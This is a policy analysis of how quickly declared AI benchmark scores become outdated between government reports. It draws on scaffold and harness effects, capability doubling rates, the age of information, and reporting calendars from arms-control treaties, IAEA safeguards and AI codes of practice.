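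That last result may appear to conflict with AISI's because METR started from an already generous token budget and most of its tasks are short. AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that take skilled people longer, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A budget of 8 million tokens may therefore have been enough for nearly every METR task that Opus 4.5 could solve at all. METR also notes that the commercial scaffolds it tested were designed for a human to check in occasionally, whereas its tests run without one.

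### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on one day

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions and scores it on how few actions it needs compared with human players. In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low and published its findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the text passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in the result.

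ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, then made a similar comparison with OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on games it keeps private. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning and compacts long records. ARC Prize published both scores on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model.

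The gap between the two scores reflects the score's sensitivity to the harness, not staleness. The weights and the games were the same in both tests, and only the harness changed. The adapter relied on features that any developer could already use, as the technology news site TNW notes in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the notation used earlier, only e differed, and both values of e were available on the same date. If the US government had declared 62.7% on that date, the declaration would already have understated Astra's ability by 37 points, and waiting until December would not have widened this gap.

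A limit on spending would not have closed the gap either, since the 99.9% run with the adapter cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run with the Standard harness cost $26,098. The harness also changed how much the reasoning setting mattered. Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, where the lowest score came with reasoning switched off.

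A change of harness can be mistaken for rapid progress. TNW admits that it and other outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. Of the 92-point difference, 55 points separate the two models on the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing the harness. If a state tested with a plain harness for one declaration and with its developers' own harness for the next, the government receiving the scores could likewise overestimate its rival's progress.

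NVIDIA's work on Claude Opus 5 is closer to a real case of a score ageing, because the higher score came after the first one. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3 as of 24 July. NVIDIA later self-reported 100% for the same model inside its own agent system, AVO. If NVIDIA's engineers needed those weeks to devise AVO, a score declared in July did go out of date. But if most of the rise came from better memory handling, which OpenAI had already described that month, much of it was available from the start.

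### Whether newer models gain less

These gains may shrink, because scaffolds make up for things a model does badly, such as planning or keeping track of its work, and developers train those skills into the next model. Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that future models might rely less on scaffolds and special tools, although they called the prediction very uncertain. Land expects the gap between a system like his and the best single model inside it to narrow. If the gains do shrink, a newer model's score should rise less after it is declared than an older model's.

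The table gives the time from each model's release, or from its first known test, to the higher score.

| Model | Who tried to raise the score | Before | After | Time to the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | METR's scaffold | No significant change | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | METR | METR's scaffold | No significant change | 3 months |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025), with two other models | Land | 52.9% | 72.9% | 2 weeks at most to submission, 2 months to the result |
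| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Google | 19% | 48% | 3 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (METR tested it in June 2026) | OpenAI | 13.3% | 38.3% | About 1 month after METR's test |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | NVIDIA | 30% | 100% | About 2 months at most |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | ARC Prize | 62.7% | 99.9% | Same day |

Time since release explains little of the difference in gains here. The two models that had been out longest in METR's comparison showed no measurable gain, while Astra gained 37 points immediately. Land's case suggests why the higher scores came so early. He had developed his design over the autumn on older models, so when GPT-5.2 appeared he put it into a nearly finished system. Developers can use a new model with scaffolds built over years on the day it comes out, so most of what outsiders can add may be available almost at once.

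The last three rows also don't show gains shrinking, though they are hard to compare. Astra's score rose by a factor of 1.6 while GPT-5.6 Sol's nearly tripled, but Astra ended with almost no room left to gain more. It covered almost all of the distance between its first score and 100%, whereas Sol covered only 29%. OpenAI also tested Sol on a different set of games.

AISI's results are more direct evidence against the argument. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually score higher at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks and solve them more reliably. Over the year before AISI's July post, the trend in cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens per task than at 2.5 million. A test with a small fixed budget would therefore have understated the newest models' capabilities the most.

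However, simple scaffolds seem to be catching up with elaborate ones. METR's result is the best evidence, because it compared two competent designs on the same tasks. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, cites research on a scaffold that stored the game history in a log and looked up only the relevant parts. That scaffold scored about as well as specialised systems while using 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 5 alone scored 90.4% in July 2026, less than six months after ARC Prize announced a score of 72.9% for Land's 29-answer system.

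These findings are consistent if clever scaffold design is becoming less useful while memory and working time are not. Newer models may need less guidance on planning a task, but they can do more with a long budget and an intact record of their work, so they lose more when tested without them. If the rival got its 47 with a sound, simple scaffold and a budget at which the score had stopped rising, METR's results suggest that the same weights would score about the same in June. If it used a small budget and discarded the model's reasoning, the score could perhaps double within weeks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of scores against budgets instead of a single number, which would let the official see whether the score was still rising when the rival stopped the test.

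All the 2026 work described here left the models' weights unchanged, so the 2023 survey remains the main guide to light further training, and its examples come from models several generations old. The large gains in the table are probably not typical, because people have more reason to publish a scaffold that raises scores than one that makes no difference. It also remains unclear how much a carefully measured score rises over a full year. Davidson and colleagues listed the rate at which such methods improve as a question for future research, but nobody seems to have answered it by retesting one frozen model at regular intervals with the best methods of each date.

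## Calculating the error that builds up between reports

The official holding the January score of 47 cannot see what the rival's engineers have done since then. If she knows roughly how fast AI capabilities are rising, she can estimate the score's current error from the number of days that have passed. Two governments can use the same calculation to compare reporting schedules before they agree to one.

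### How old a declared score gets

Suppose a state tests its best model every T months, and the other government receives each score D months after the test. Each score is D months old when it arrives and D + T months old when the next one replaces it, so the latest score is D + T/2 months old on average. With tests every six months and a two-month delay, the latest score is between two and eight months old, and five months old on average.

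Communications engineers call this quantity the age of information. The idea goes back to Kaul, Yates and Gruteser's *Real-time status* (2012), which studied how often people and sensors should send updates about themselves over a network. Updates sent too rarely leave the recipient with old information, while updates sent too often wait in a queue and are old when they arrive. The paper found that the best rate differs both from the one that makes the fullest use of the network and from the one that delivers each message fastest. Yates and Kaul's *Real-Time Status Updating* showed that a best rate also exists when other traffic shares the queue.

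Declarations can also queue at the government office that checks them. Suppose a rival reports every four weeks and one team needs six weeks to check each report. The team falls two weeks further behind with every report, and it finishes the twelfth 28 weeks after receiving it. With quarterly reports, the same team would finish each one in six weeks. The delay D therefore depends partly on the reporting interval T, and reporting too often can make scores older by the time they are checked.

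A report's age doesn't show whether the score has changed since. Engineers have since proposed an "age of incorrect information", cited in *Towards a Sustainable Age of Information Metric* (2026), which counts only the time during which the recipient has been wrong. The official would prefer that measure, but to calculate it she would need to know when the rival's score changed, which is what she is trying to find out. So she has to combine the plain age with an estimate of the score's rate of change.

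### From age to error

If a quantity doubles every d months, then A months after the test it is 2^(A/d) times the declared value. METR's time horizons have grown roughly this way. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses METR's results to estimate that the length of software task that the strongest models complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months if Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is included. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also puts the doubling time at roughly four months.

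The table takes d as 4 months and D as 2.

| Interval between tests | Greatest age | Declared score too low by a factor of | Average age | Factor at the average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 months | 11.3 | 8 months | 4.0 |
| 6 months | 8 months | 4.0 | 5 months | 2.4 |
| 3 months | 5 months | 2.4 | 3.5 months | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 3 months | 1.7 | 2.5 months | 1.5 |
| None (continuous testing) | 2 months | 1.4 | 2 months | 1.4 |

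With yearly reports, a state that declared a horizon of five hours could have a model with a horizon of 57 hours by the time the next report arrived. Even if the state tested continuously and sent every result, the delay alone would make the scores about 29% too low by the time the other government read them.

The greatest error is the product of two factors, 2^(D/d) for the delay and 2^(T/d) for the interval, and more frequent tests reduce only the second. A state that tests monthly and takes two months to deliver the results has the same greatest error, a factor of 1.7, as one that tests quarterly and delivers at once, because in both cases the score is never more than three months old. But the quarterly scores are 1.5 months old on average and the monthly ones 2.5, and the quarterly state runs four tests a year instead of twelve. Cutting a month from the delay reduces the average age by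 a month, while cutting a month from the interval reduces it by only half a month.

A state that reports once a year should still shorten the interval first. Reporting every six months would cut its maximum error from 11.3 to 4, while removing the two-month delay would cut it only to 8. Once the interval is shorter than four months, removing a two-month delay reduces the error more than halving the interval does.

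Long intervals also make the calculation depend heavily on d, which nobody knows well. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon in its own cybersecurity tasks was doubling every 8 months. Its February 2026 estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than that trend implied. Lyptus Research, a security research firm, used METR's method and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

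If two governments had chosen yearly reports in November 2025 based on AISI's estimate of 8 months, they would have expected a greatest error of 3.4. AISI's new estimate in February 2026 would have raised that to 7.9. With quarterly reports, the same revision would have raised the error only from 1.5 to 2.1. AISI warns that only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, that the newest models solve nearly all of those, and that the February estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which model is left out.

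The official's score of 47 is out of 100 tasks, so it can't keep doubling. She can estimate its growth from METR's curve, in which the odds of success are proportional to the horizon raised to the power β. By 1 June the score is 142 days old, or 4.7 months, and a horizon that doubles every four months would have grown 2.2-fold. If the tasks are all of similar length and β is 1, the odds also grow 2.2-fold, from 47:53 to about 2:1, and the score rises to about 67. If β is 0.5, it rises to about 57. Both figures assume that the 47 came from the rival's best model in January and the rival has kept pace with the models METR measured.

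### The same error on a linear scale

Some capability measures, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, do not grow by doubling. Epoch AI describes the index as combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale, so that models can be compared even after they reach the top of a single benchmark. Its units are abstract, with GPT-5 fixed at 150. Epoch AI also fits a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score on that benchmark.

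The index has risen in a roughly straight line. Epoch AI finds, using data from 1 September 2026, that the best score has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 after April 2024. On a linear scale, the error is the yearly rate times A/12. With yearly reports and a two-month delay, a score can therefore be about 17 points too low before the next one arrives. The error falls to between 9 and 10 points with half-yearly reports, about 6 with quarterly reports, and between 3.5 and 4 with monthly reports.

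Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, 17 points above GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. Under yearly reporting, a government could be planning around GPT-5 while its rival was using Astra.

An error of 17 points on an index score of 150 describes much the same progress as an elevenfold error in time horizon, though it looks much milder. At four months per doubling, time horizons double three times a year while the index gains about 15 points, so one doubling corresponds to about 5 points. Fourteen months contain three and a half doublings, which multiply the time horizon by about eleven and add about 17.5 points to the index. When Epoch AI compares the two trends, it takes the logarithm of METR's horizons, which turns steady doubling into a roughly straight line. If two governments agreed to tolerate a "ten percent" error without settling the scale, they could have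 very different amounts of progress in mind.

Uncertainty in the index limits how much more frequent reports can help. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder on its September list, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about 3 points either way. Monthly reports with a two-month delay would leave an error of about that size, so testing more often than that would mostly measure noise. Re-estimating the index can also change a score. Another edition of Epoch AI's table gives the same model 161.0 instead of 162.5, a difference equal to more than a month of progress.

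### Whose rate it is

These rates describe a succession of record-breaking models, so they apply to frontier scores. Applying them to a fixed model's score would greatly exaggerate how outdated it is. Gains on a fixed model have no known yearly rate, and a formula based on the score's age fits them poorly because much of the error may already be present on the day of the test.

A declared score can also go out of date when a developer keeps training a model under the same name. After AISI published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview, it received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the weights) that completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, including one that no model had finished before. A government relying on the first results would have had an outdated estimate of Mythos Preview's capabilities within weeks or months, even though no new model had been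 announced.

A state's frontier may also advance at a different pace from the world's. American companies developed all 13 of the record holders on Epoch AI's list since September 2024, so the 14 points a year is effectively an American rate, and a government watching China would need a separate one. On Epoch AI's table, the best Chinese score rose from 133.1 for DeepSeek-V3 on 26 December 2024 to 157.3 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, or about 16 points a year. Starting the calculation 25 days later, with DeepSeek-R1 at 139.7, lowers the estimate by about a quarter, to about 12 points a year.

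### The part of the change that nobody can predict

If a rival's capability grew at a steady, known rate, the official could update an old score by multiplying it by 2^(A/d) or adding the right number of points. The remaining error comes from departures from the trend. Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 170 at the end of 2026, but its 90% prediction interval for a record model released then runs from 166 to 176. That interval assumes that the trend will hold, and AISI's revision of its estimated doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 shows how quickly a trend estimate can change.

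Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analyse a quantity that wanders without any reliable trend. They have in mind a firm that has put an AI agent to work and must decide how often to pay people to check it. In their model, the agent's true quality moves by a random amount each week, up or down. The uncertainty about it falls after each evaluation and then grows again. The firm wants the interval h, in weeks, that minimises its average weekly cost:

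c/h + k(P₀ + qh/2)

- c is the cost of one evaluation.
- q is the variance of the unpredictable movement in one week. If q is 1 squared point, the score typically drifts 2 points in 4 weeks and 5 points in 25, because the typical drift grows with the square root of time.
- P₀ is the variance left just after an evaluation, since even a fresh test is imprecise.
- k is the weekly cost to the firm of each unit of variance, which measures how much it loses by acting on a wrong estimate.

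Lengthening the interval spreads the cost of an evaluation over more weeks but lets more uncertainty build up. Where one evaluation's imprecision is small compared with the drift between evaluations, P₀ barely depends on h, and the sum is smallest at

h* = √(2c/(kq))

Suppose an evaluation costs $200,000, each squared point of uncertainty costs $1,000 a week, and the drift variance q is 1. The best interval is √400, or 20 weeks. If q rises fourfold, the best interval falls to √100, or 10 weeks. It halves rather than falling to a quarter because testing more often costs more, so the firm accepts some of the extra uncertainty. The interval needn't be exact. In the first case, testing every 20 weeks costs $20,000 a week in total, apart from the fixed part due to P₀, while testing every 10 or 40 weeks costs $25,000.

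Zhang and Esposito leave out the delay between test and report, but it is easy to add. A delay of D weeks adds qD to the variance at every moment, which costs kqD a week. In the example, an eight-week delay would cost $8,000 a week. The extra term doesn't contain h, so the best interval stays at 20 weeks, and a government that tested more often to make up for slow delivery would waste money.

The model also gives a time at which a reading stops being informative. If M is the smallest change the firm cares about, the typical drift reaches M after

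s = (M² − P₀)/q

weeks. In the example, with M at 5 points and P₀ at 4 squared points, that is 21 weeks. An eight-week delay uses up eight of them before the other government sees the score. Fourfold drift cuts this period to a quarter, to about 5 weeks, although it only halves the best interval.

### What five weeks means

Zhang and Esposito applied the model to an AI agent that interviews job applicants by voice and video for micro1, a recruitment firm. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one every two weeks, on nine aspects such as latency and how the agent handled interruptions. After adjusting for differences between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimated how much the agent's quality changed between batches for reasons not recorded in the firm's change log.

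That unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, on a scale where 1 is the spread of scores between individual interviews. The largest measured effect of any planned update was 0.20, and the uncertainty reached that size after about five weeks without an evaluation. The 95% interval for the drift rate gives a range of 1 to 21 weeks, which is wide because 14 batches are too few to estimate a variance well. Zhang and Esposito didn't compute the best interval between evaluations because they didn't know the total cost of an evaluation or what the firm lost through errors.

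Governments can't use the five-week figure, because it is based on how reliably one firm's agent did its everyday job, whereas a declared score is usually meant to show the best a model can do. The firm also pays for its own evaluations and bears the losses from its own mistakes. Between states, the declaring state pays c but the receiving state bears most of the loss that k measures, so a declaring state that set its own schedule would probably test less often than the formula implies.

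The model also assumes that losses grow with the square of the error. A government may instead care little about an error of a few points either way until the rival crosses some dangerous threshold, and then care a great deal. The square-root rule is still a rough guide to how a schedule should change when drift speeds up or tests get cheaper, but no government has a defensible value for k.

### Drift and jumps

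In the interview data, the quality score moved in a few steps and otherwise stayed roughly constant, instead of drifting as the model assumes. Zhang and Esposito re-estimated the drift after letting the score jump freely at the firm's three updates and at one unexplained change in late May. They found no remaining drift, though their data could have missed a modest amount. They therefore treat the five weeks as the point at which a firm relying on its own records would have been wrong by about as much as a large update, not as a forecast that the error grows smoothly.

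Frontier scores also move in steps, because they rise only when a developer produces a better model. The top model on Epoch AI's index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had led for about a year. The number of changes is slightly uncertain, because Claude Fable 5 narrowly leads GPT-5.5 Pro in one edition of Epoch AI's table and narrowly trails it in the other.

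The lead changed 17 times in about 28 months, or 0.6 times a month. At that rate, with yearly reports and a two-month delay, it would change eight or nine times between the test behind one score and the arrival of the next score. With quarterly reports it would change three times, about one of them during the delay. In the official's example, the declaration took 50 days to arrive, almost exactly the median time a model held the lead. If the lead among the rival's models changed that often, and the rival's testers had run the test on the day the model took the lead, there would be about an even chance that a better model had overtaken it before she opened the report.

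The steps between record scores vary in size. On Epoch AI's list of record holders since September 2024, the smallest step is 0.3 points, from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, and the largest is 6 points, from o1-mini to o1, which is about five months of progress at the average rate. A smooth formula works fairly well over a year, when many steps add up to something close to the trend. It works worst over the short intervals that two careful governments would choose, when there may be only one step or none.

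Suppose a government had received GPT-5's score when the model was released on 7 August 2025. By 17 November, the smooth formula would have put the error at almost 4 points, but the actual error was 0.3. Gemini 3 Pro came out the next day and raised the error to 3.1. Under smooth drift, an eight-week-old score is always worse than a one-week-old score. When scores rise in jumps, the older score is just as good if nobody has released a better model since, and even a one-week-old score may already be wrong if somebody has.

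If a state runs its test just before a better model comes out, the score it declares can be out of date for most of the reporting cycle. Between 9 June and 2 September 2026, no model scored higher on Epoch AI's index than Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September and scored 167. Suppose the United States had been declaring the score of its best released model every quarter, with a two-month delay, and had run a test on 1 September. The other government would have received 162.5 on 1 November and relied on it until 1 February, although the score had been out of date since 3 September.

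## Reports on a fixed calendar

Two governments could limit these errors by agreeing on a fixed calendar, under which each declares its scores on set dates whether or not anything has changed. They would then have to choose the reporting cycle, the interval between those dates. States have exchanged other declarations this way for decades, mostly once a year. Nuclear inspectors instead base the interval between inspections on how quickly a state could turn its material into a weapon.

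### Intervals in existing agreements

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to declare, within 90 days after the end of each year, what its plants did with certain chemicals that could be used in weapons. The state must also declare its plans for the next year at least 60 days before that year begins. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention should send their forms by 15 April, covering the previous calendar year.

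The 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) exchange military data every year under the Vienna Document, a politically binding agreement from 1990. According to the OSCE, the data cover manpower, major weapons, deployment plans and budgets. The text in the OSCE yearbook for 1995/96 requires the data by 15 December and makes them valid as of the following 1 January, so states report before the date the data describe. A state with no forces to report must say so.

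New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, had a shorter cycle, with the two countries exchanging data on their forces every six months. They also notified each other of individual changes in between, sending more than 25,000 notifications in about ten years, or roughly seven a day, according to the Uzbek site buzb.uz's *New START expires*. The half-yearly data therefore served more to check a running record than to provide new information.

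| Agreement | Interval | Delivery | Age of the information just before the next report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (past activities) | 1 year | Within 90 days of the end of the year | About 15 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1 year | By 15 April | About 15.5 months |
| Vienna Document | 1 year | By 15 December, for 1 January | About 11.5 months |
| New START | 6 months | Scheduled data, with notifications in between | 6 months plus delivery time, unless a notification had updated it |

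An AI time horizon that doubled every four months would grow about sevenfold in 11.5 months and thirteenfold in 15. The yearly dates seem to follow ministries' accounting year rather than any estimate of how fast armies or chemical plants can change. Even armies can change too fast for yearly reports. When Russian forces gathered near Ukraine in 2021, Ukraine had to ask about them through a separate procedure, as Rosa Hernández reported in *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023). Russia refused to answer, insisting it had no duty to.

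New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 while promising to respect the limits, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. The United States then stopped sharing its own data. Afterwards, it could assess only that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during part of 2024, according to *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists. Russia offered to keep to the limits informally, without verification, but Washington had not replied, Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The two countries will reportedly keep talking about a successor, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*.

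The data exchange ended three years before the limits did. A declaration of AI scores would come with no limits, so if one side stopped reporting, the other would have no remaining commitment to hold it to.

### How nuclear inspectors choose their intervals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses into weapons. Its inspectors want to discover a diversion before the state has finished a bomb, so they start from the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a nuclear device.

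The estimate assumes that the factories exist, that the state has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and that it has already built and tested the device's non-nuclear parts. It leaves out the time needed to transport the material and assemble the device.

The agency then sets a detection time, the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. In a state where it has not ruled out undeclared nuclear material and activities, the detection time should roughly match the conversion time. The agency's 2001 Safeguards Glossary gives the resulting timeliness goal for each category of material, and these goals determine how often inspectors visit.

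| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same elements in unused compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same elements in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals are as long as the longest conversion times, or longer. A state that diverted enough plutonium metal for a bomb the day after an inspection could have the parts ready within ten days, and the inspectors might not notice for another three weeks. The state would still have to expect them to find out, which may deter it.

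The IAEA keeps the same conversion times in its 2022 glossary but describes a different way of planning inspections. It now designs an approach for each state that considers the state's nuclear industry, technical skill and cooperation with inspectors, among other factors. Once the agency concludes that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, it can reduce inspection effort at some facilities. Two states with the same material may therefore face different schedules.

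### The rule as an inequality

The reasoning behind these goals applies to any declaration meant to give warning. Suppose a state starts work the day after a test. The other government will receive the next result after T + D, the interval between tests plus the reporting delay. If the work takes C, and the other government needs a further period R to do something about it, the warning arrives in time only if

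T + D + R ≤ C

The reporting interval, the delay and the response together must take less time than the state needs to do whatever the report is meant to reveal. If D + R alone is longer than C, no interval is short enough.

An inspection that comes too late can still deter states from diverting plutonium, because diversion is a breach. If an agreement only required states to declare AI scores, building a better model would not breach it, so there would be no offence to deter. A late declaration would be useful only as information, so the argument for meeting the inequality is stronger for AI scores than for plutonium.

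### A conversion time for AI

For AI, C might be the time a rival needs to build a better scaffold, finish a post-training update or train a successor. The table uses assumed times of one week to deliver a result and two weeks for the other government to respond.

| What the rival does | Time in recent cases | Longest interval that gives warning |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a better scaffold | None to about a month | 9 days at most, and often none |
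| Finishes a post-training update | About 2 to 3 months | 6 to 10 weeks |
| Trains a successor | About 8 to 13 months | 7 to 12 months |

The scaffold times come from the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol cases. No reporting calendar can keep up with gains that appear on the day of release or within a month of it, so the test itself has to account for them.

The times for updates are less certain because developers seldom disclose how they made a new version. OpenAI's March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 were three months apart, and METR added Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to its list 63 days apart, but outsiders don't know how much of either change came from further training of existing weights. If 63 days is about right, a state would have to report every six weeks and deliver each score within a week to leave two weeks for a response. The official's rival took 50 days to deliver its January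 score. With two weeks for a response, the total is 64 days, so even continuous testing would have warned her too late.

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and a successor, Opus 5, in July 2026. OpenAI took 13 months to go from GPT-5 to Astra. Both gaps are long enough for a report every six months. But release dates probably exaggerate the time available, because a developer may hold a finished model for weeks or months before announcing it.

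The choice also depends on when the clock starts. Nuclear inspectors can start it when material is diverted, because they know how much the state had declared and in what form. A rival that truthfully declares its best finished model on 10 January may be a week away from finishing a much better one. The IAEA assumes that a state is well prepared. Applied to AI, that would mean treating every rival as if it had nearly finished a training run, and C would then be a few days for successors too. Governments could avoid that conclusion by declaring large training runs in progress along with the scores of finished models.

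Quarterly reports, 13 weeks apart, would give warning of most successor models but come too late for many updates. That is probably a reasonable compromise if a government cares mainly about large gains, since less important updates can wait for the next report.

### Shorter intervals near a threshold

The IAEA has a separate goal for each category of material because some materials are closer to a bomb than others. Two governments could similarly grade AI models by their distance from a dangerous score, but they would first have to agree on that score. The IAEA has an agreed quantity of concern for nuclear material, such as 8 kilograms for plutonium, but nobody has defined an equivalent for AI.

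Suppose states set the threshold at a time horizon of 100 hours on a set of cybersecurity tasks, and that horizons double every four months. A state that declared a horizon of h hours would then reach the threshold in 4 × log₂(100/h) months. That is about 17 months from 5 hours, 4 months from 50 hours, and 39 days from 80 hours. These periods are not far from the agency's one-year, three-month and one-month goals, so a state could move from yearly to quarterly to monthly reports as its declared horizon rose.

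The formula assumes smooth growth, but frontier scores move in steps. The largest recent step on Epoch AI's index was 6 points, which corresponds to a horizon about 2.3 times longer. A state that declared 43 hours or more could cross the threshold with one release, so the governments should probably apply the shortest reporting interval to any state at or above that level. States with only weak models would rarely have to report, which would save effort.

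### Calendars already in use for AI

Companies and regulators have adopted intervals of three months to a year. The most detailed rule is in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that signs the code sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a model before releasing it in the EU. If the model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the developer must then update the report at least every six months and deliver each update within five business days of confirming it.

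The developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have not changed, if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe. The developer can also deliver a report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version at once and the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith.

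These exceptions save work, but they make silence hard to interpret. If the AI Office receives nothing after six months, the model may not have changed, a successor may be two weeks away, or the developer may have missed its deadline. The Vienna Document avoids this problem by requiring a state with nothing to report to say so. Two governments could adopt the same rule and include a hash of each declared model's weights to show that the weights had not changed.

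The code also doesn't guarantee fresh test results. Developers must base each six-monthly update on a full risk assessment, but they can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so a report dated June could contain a score from January. An agreement between states should therefore schedule the tests and require the test date beside each score.

Beyond a score, the code requires the developer to describe how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capability. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires declarations of planned activities for the same purpose. A government could use such a plan to judge how soon the current score would go out of date, though few governments would willingly give a rival so much detail.

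The code is voluntary. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) noted that Meta had refused to sign it, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic had expressed support. Developers that do not sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act by other means.

Other rules have different intervals:

- Microsoft's frontier governance framework of February 2025 commits the company to checking its most advanced models at least every six months for gains from fine-tuning and new tools.
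- The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 provides for a public risk report every three to six months.
- The OECD's reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, a set of voluntary commitments that began in the G7, asks companies to update their public answers to a questionnaire once a year.
- California's SB 53, a law of 2025, requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they notify in writing.

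Microsoft's rule is the closest to a schedule for retesting a fixed model, since it is meant to find gains that developers made after training. California's rule covers models that a company uses but hasn't released. A frontier score ought to include those models, but the EU's six-monthly rule leaves them out. The California law sets a date for sending summaries but doesn't require a developer to run a new test each quarter.

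Outsiders can check whether a company published a report within six months more easily than they can check most company promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%. Where a company might have to do something costly, like pausing development, most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its promise. Companies can still change the reporting interval, and Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without a clear explanation.

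### Two calendars in a row

A government that declared scores to a rival would probably have to collect them from companies first, and the two calendars would add up. Suppose companies test every T₁ months and take D₁ months to report, and the government makes a declaration every T₂ months that takes D₂ months to deliver. The greatest age of a score is then

T₁ + D₁ + T₂ + D₂

If the EU code's period of six months and one week were followed by quarterly declarations that took two months to deliver, a score could be more than 11 months old before the rival received a newer one. A horizon that doubled every four months would have grown sevenfold by then. If the government ran the test itself every quarter, with the same two-month delay, the horizon would have grown 2.4-fold before the newer score arrived.

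Most of this error disappears if the government makes companies test shortly before each declaration. This removes the interval T₁ and reduces a score's maximum age to D₁ + T₂ + D₂, or a little over five months. A government negotiating a calendar with a rival would do well to set its domestic calendar first, since a promise of quarterly declarations means little if its companies test only twice a year.

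### Holding a model back until the date has passed

A state that knows the test date can delay its best model until just after the test. A developer can hold back the last checkpoint of a training run for a week or postpone an update to the scaffold. The new score then stays out of the declarations for a full cycle plus the reporting delay, as Astra's would have in the earlier example. Nuclear inspectors face the same tactic. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another site to replace diverted material during an inspection.

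Delaying a model to get around the reporting dates achieves little if the developer sells it, because the developer loses revenue while it waits, and the other government can buy access and test the model once it is released. The delay is a problem when a state's developers or armed forces use a model privately, since they lose no sales by waiting and the other government cannot buy access.

Governments could require each declaration to give the highest score that any of the state's models had reached since the last declaration, and the date it was reached. A model that appeared the day after a test would still go unreported until the next declaration. But a state couldn't hide a strong model by setting it aside on the day of the test, and would have to delay developing the model to gain anything.

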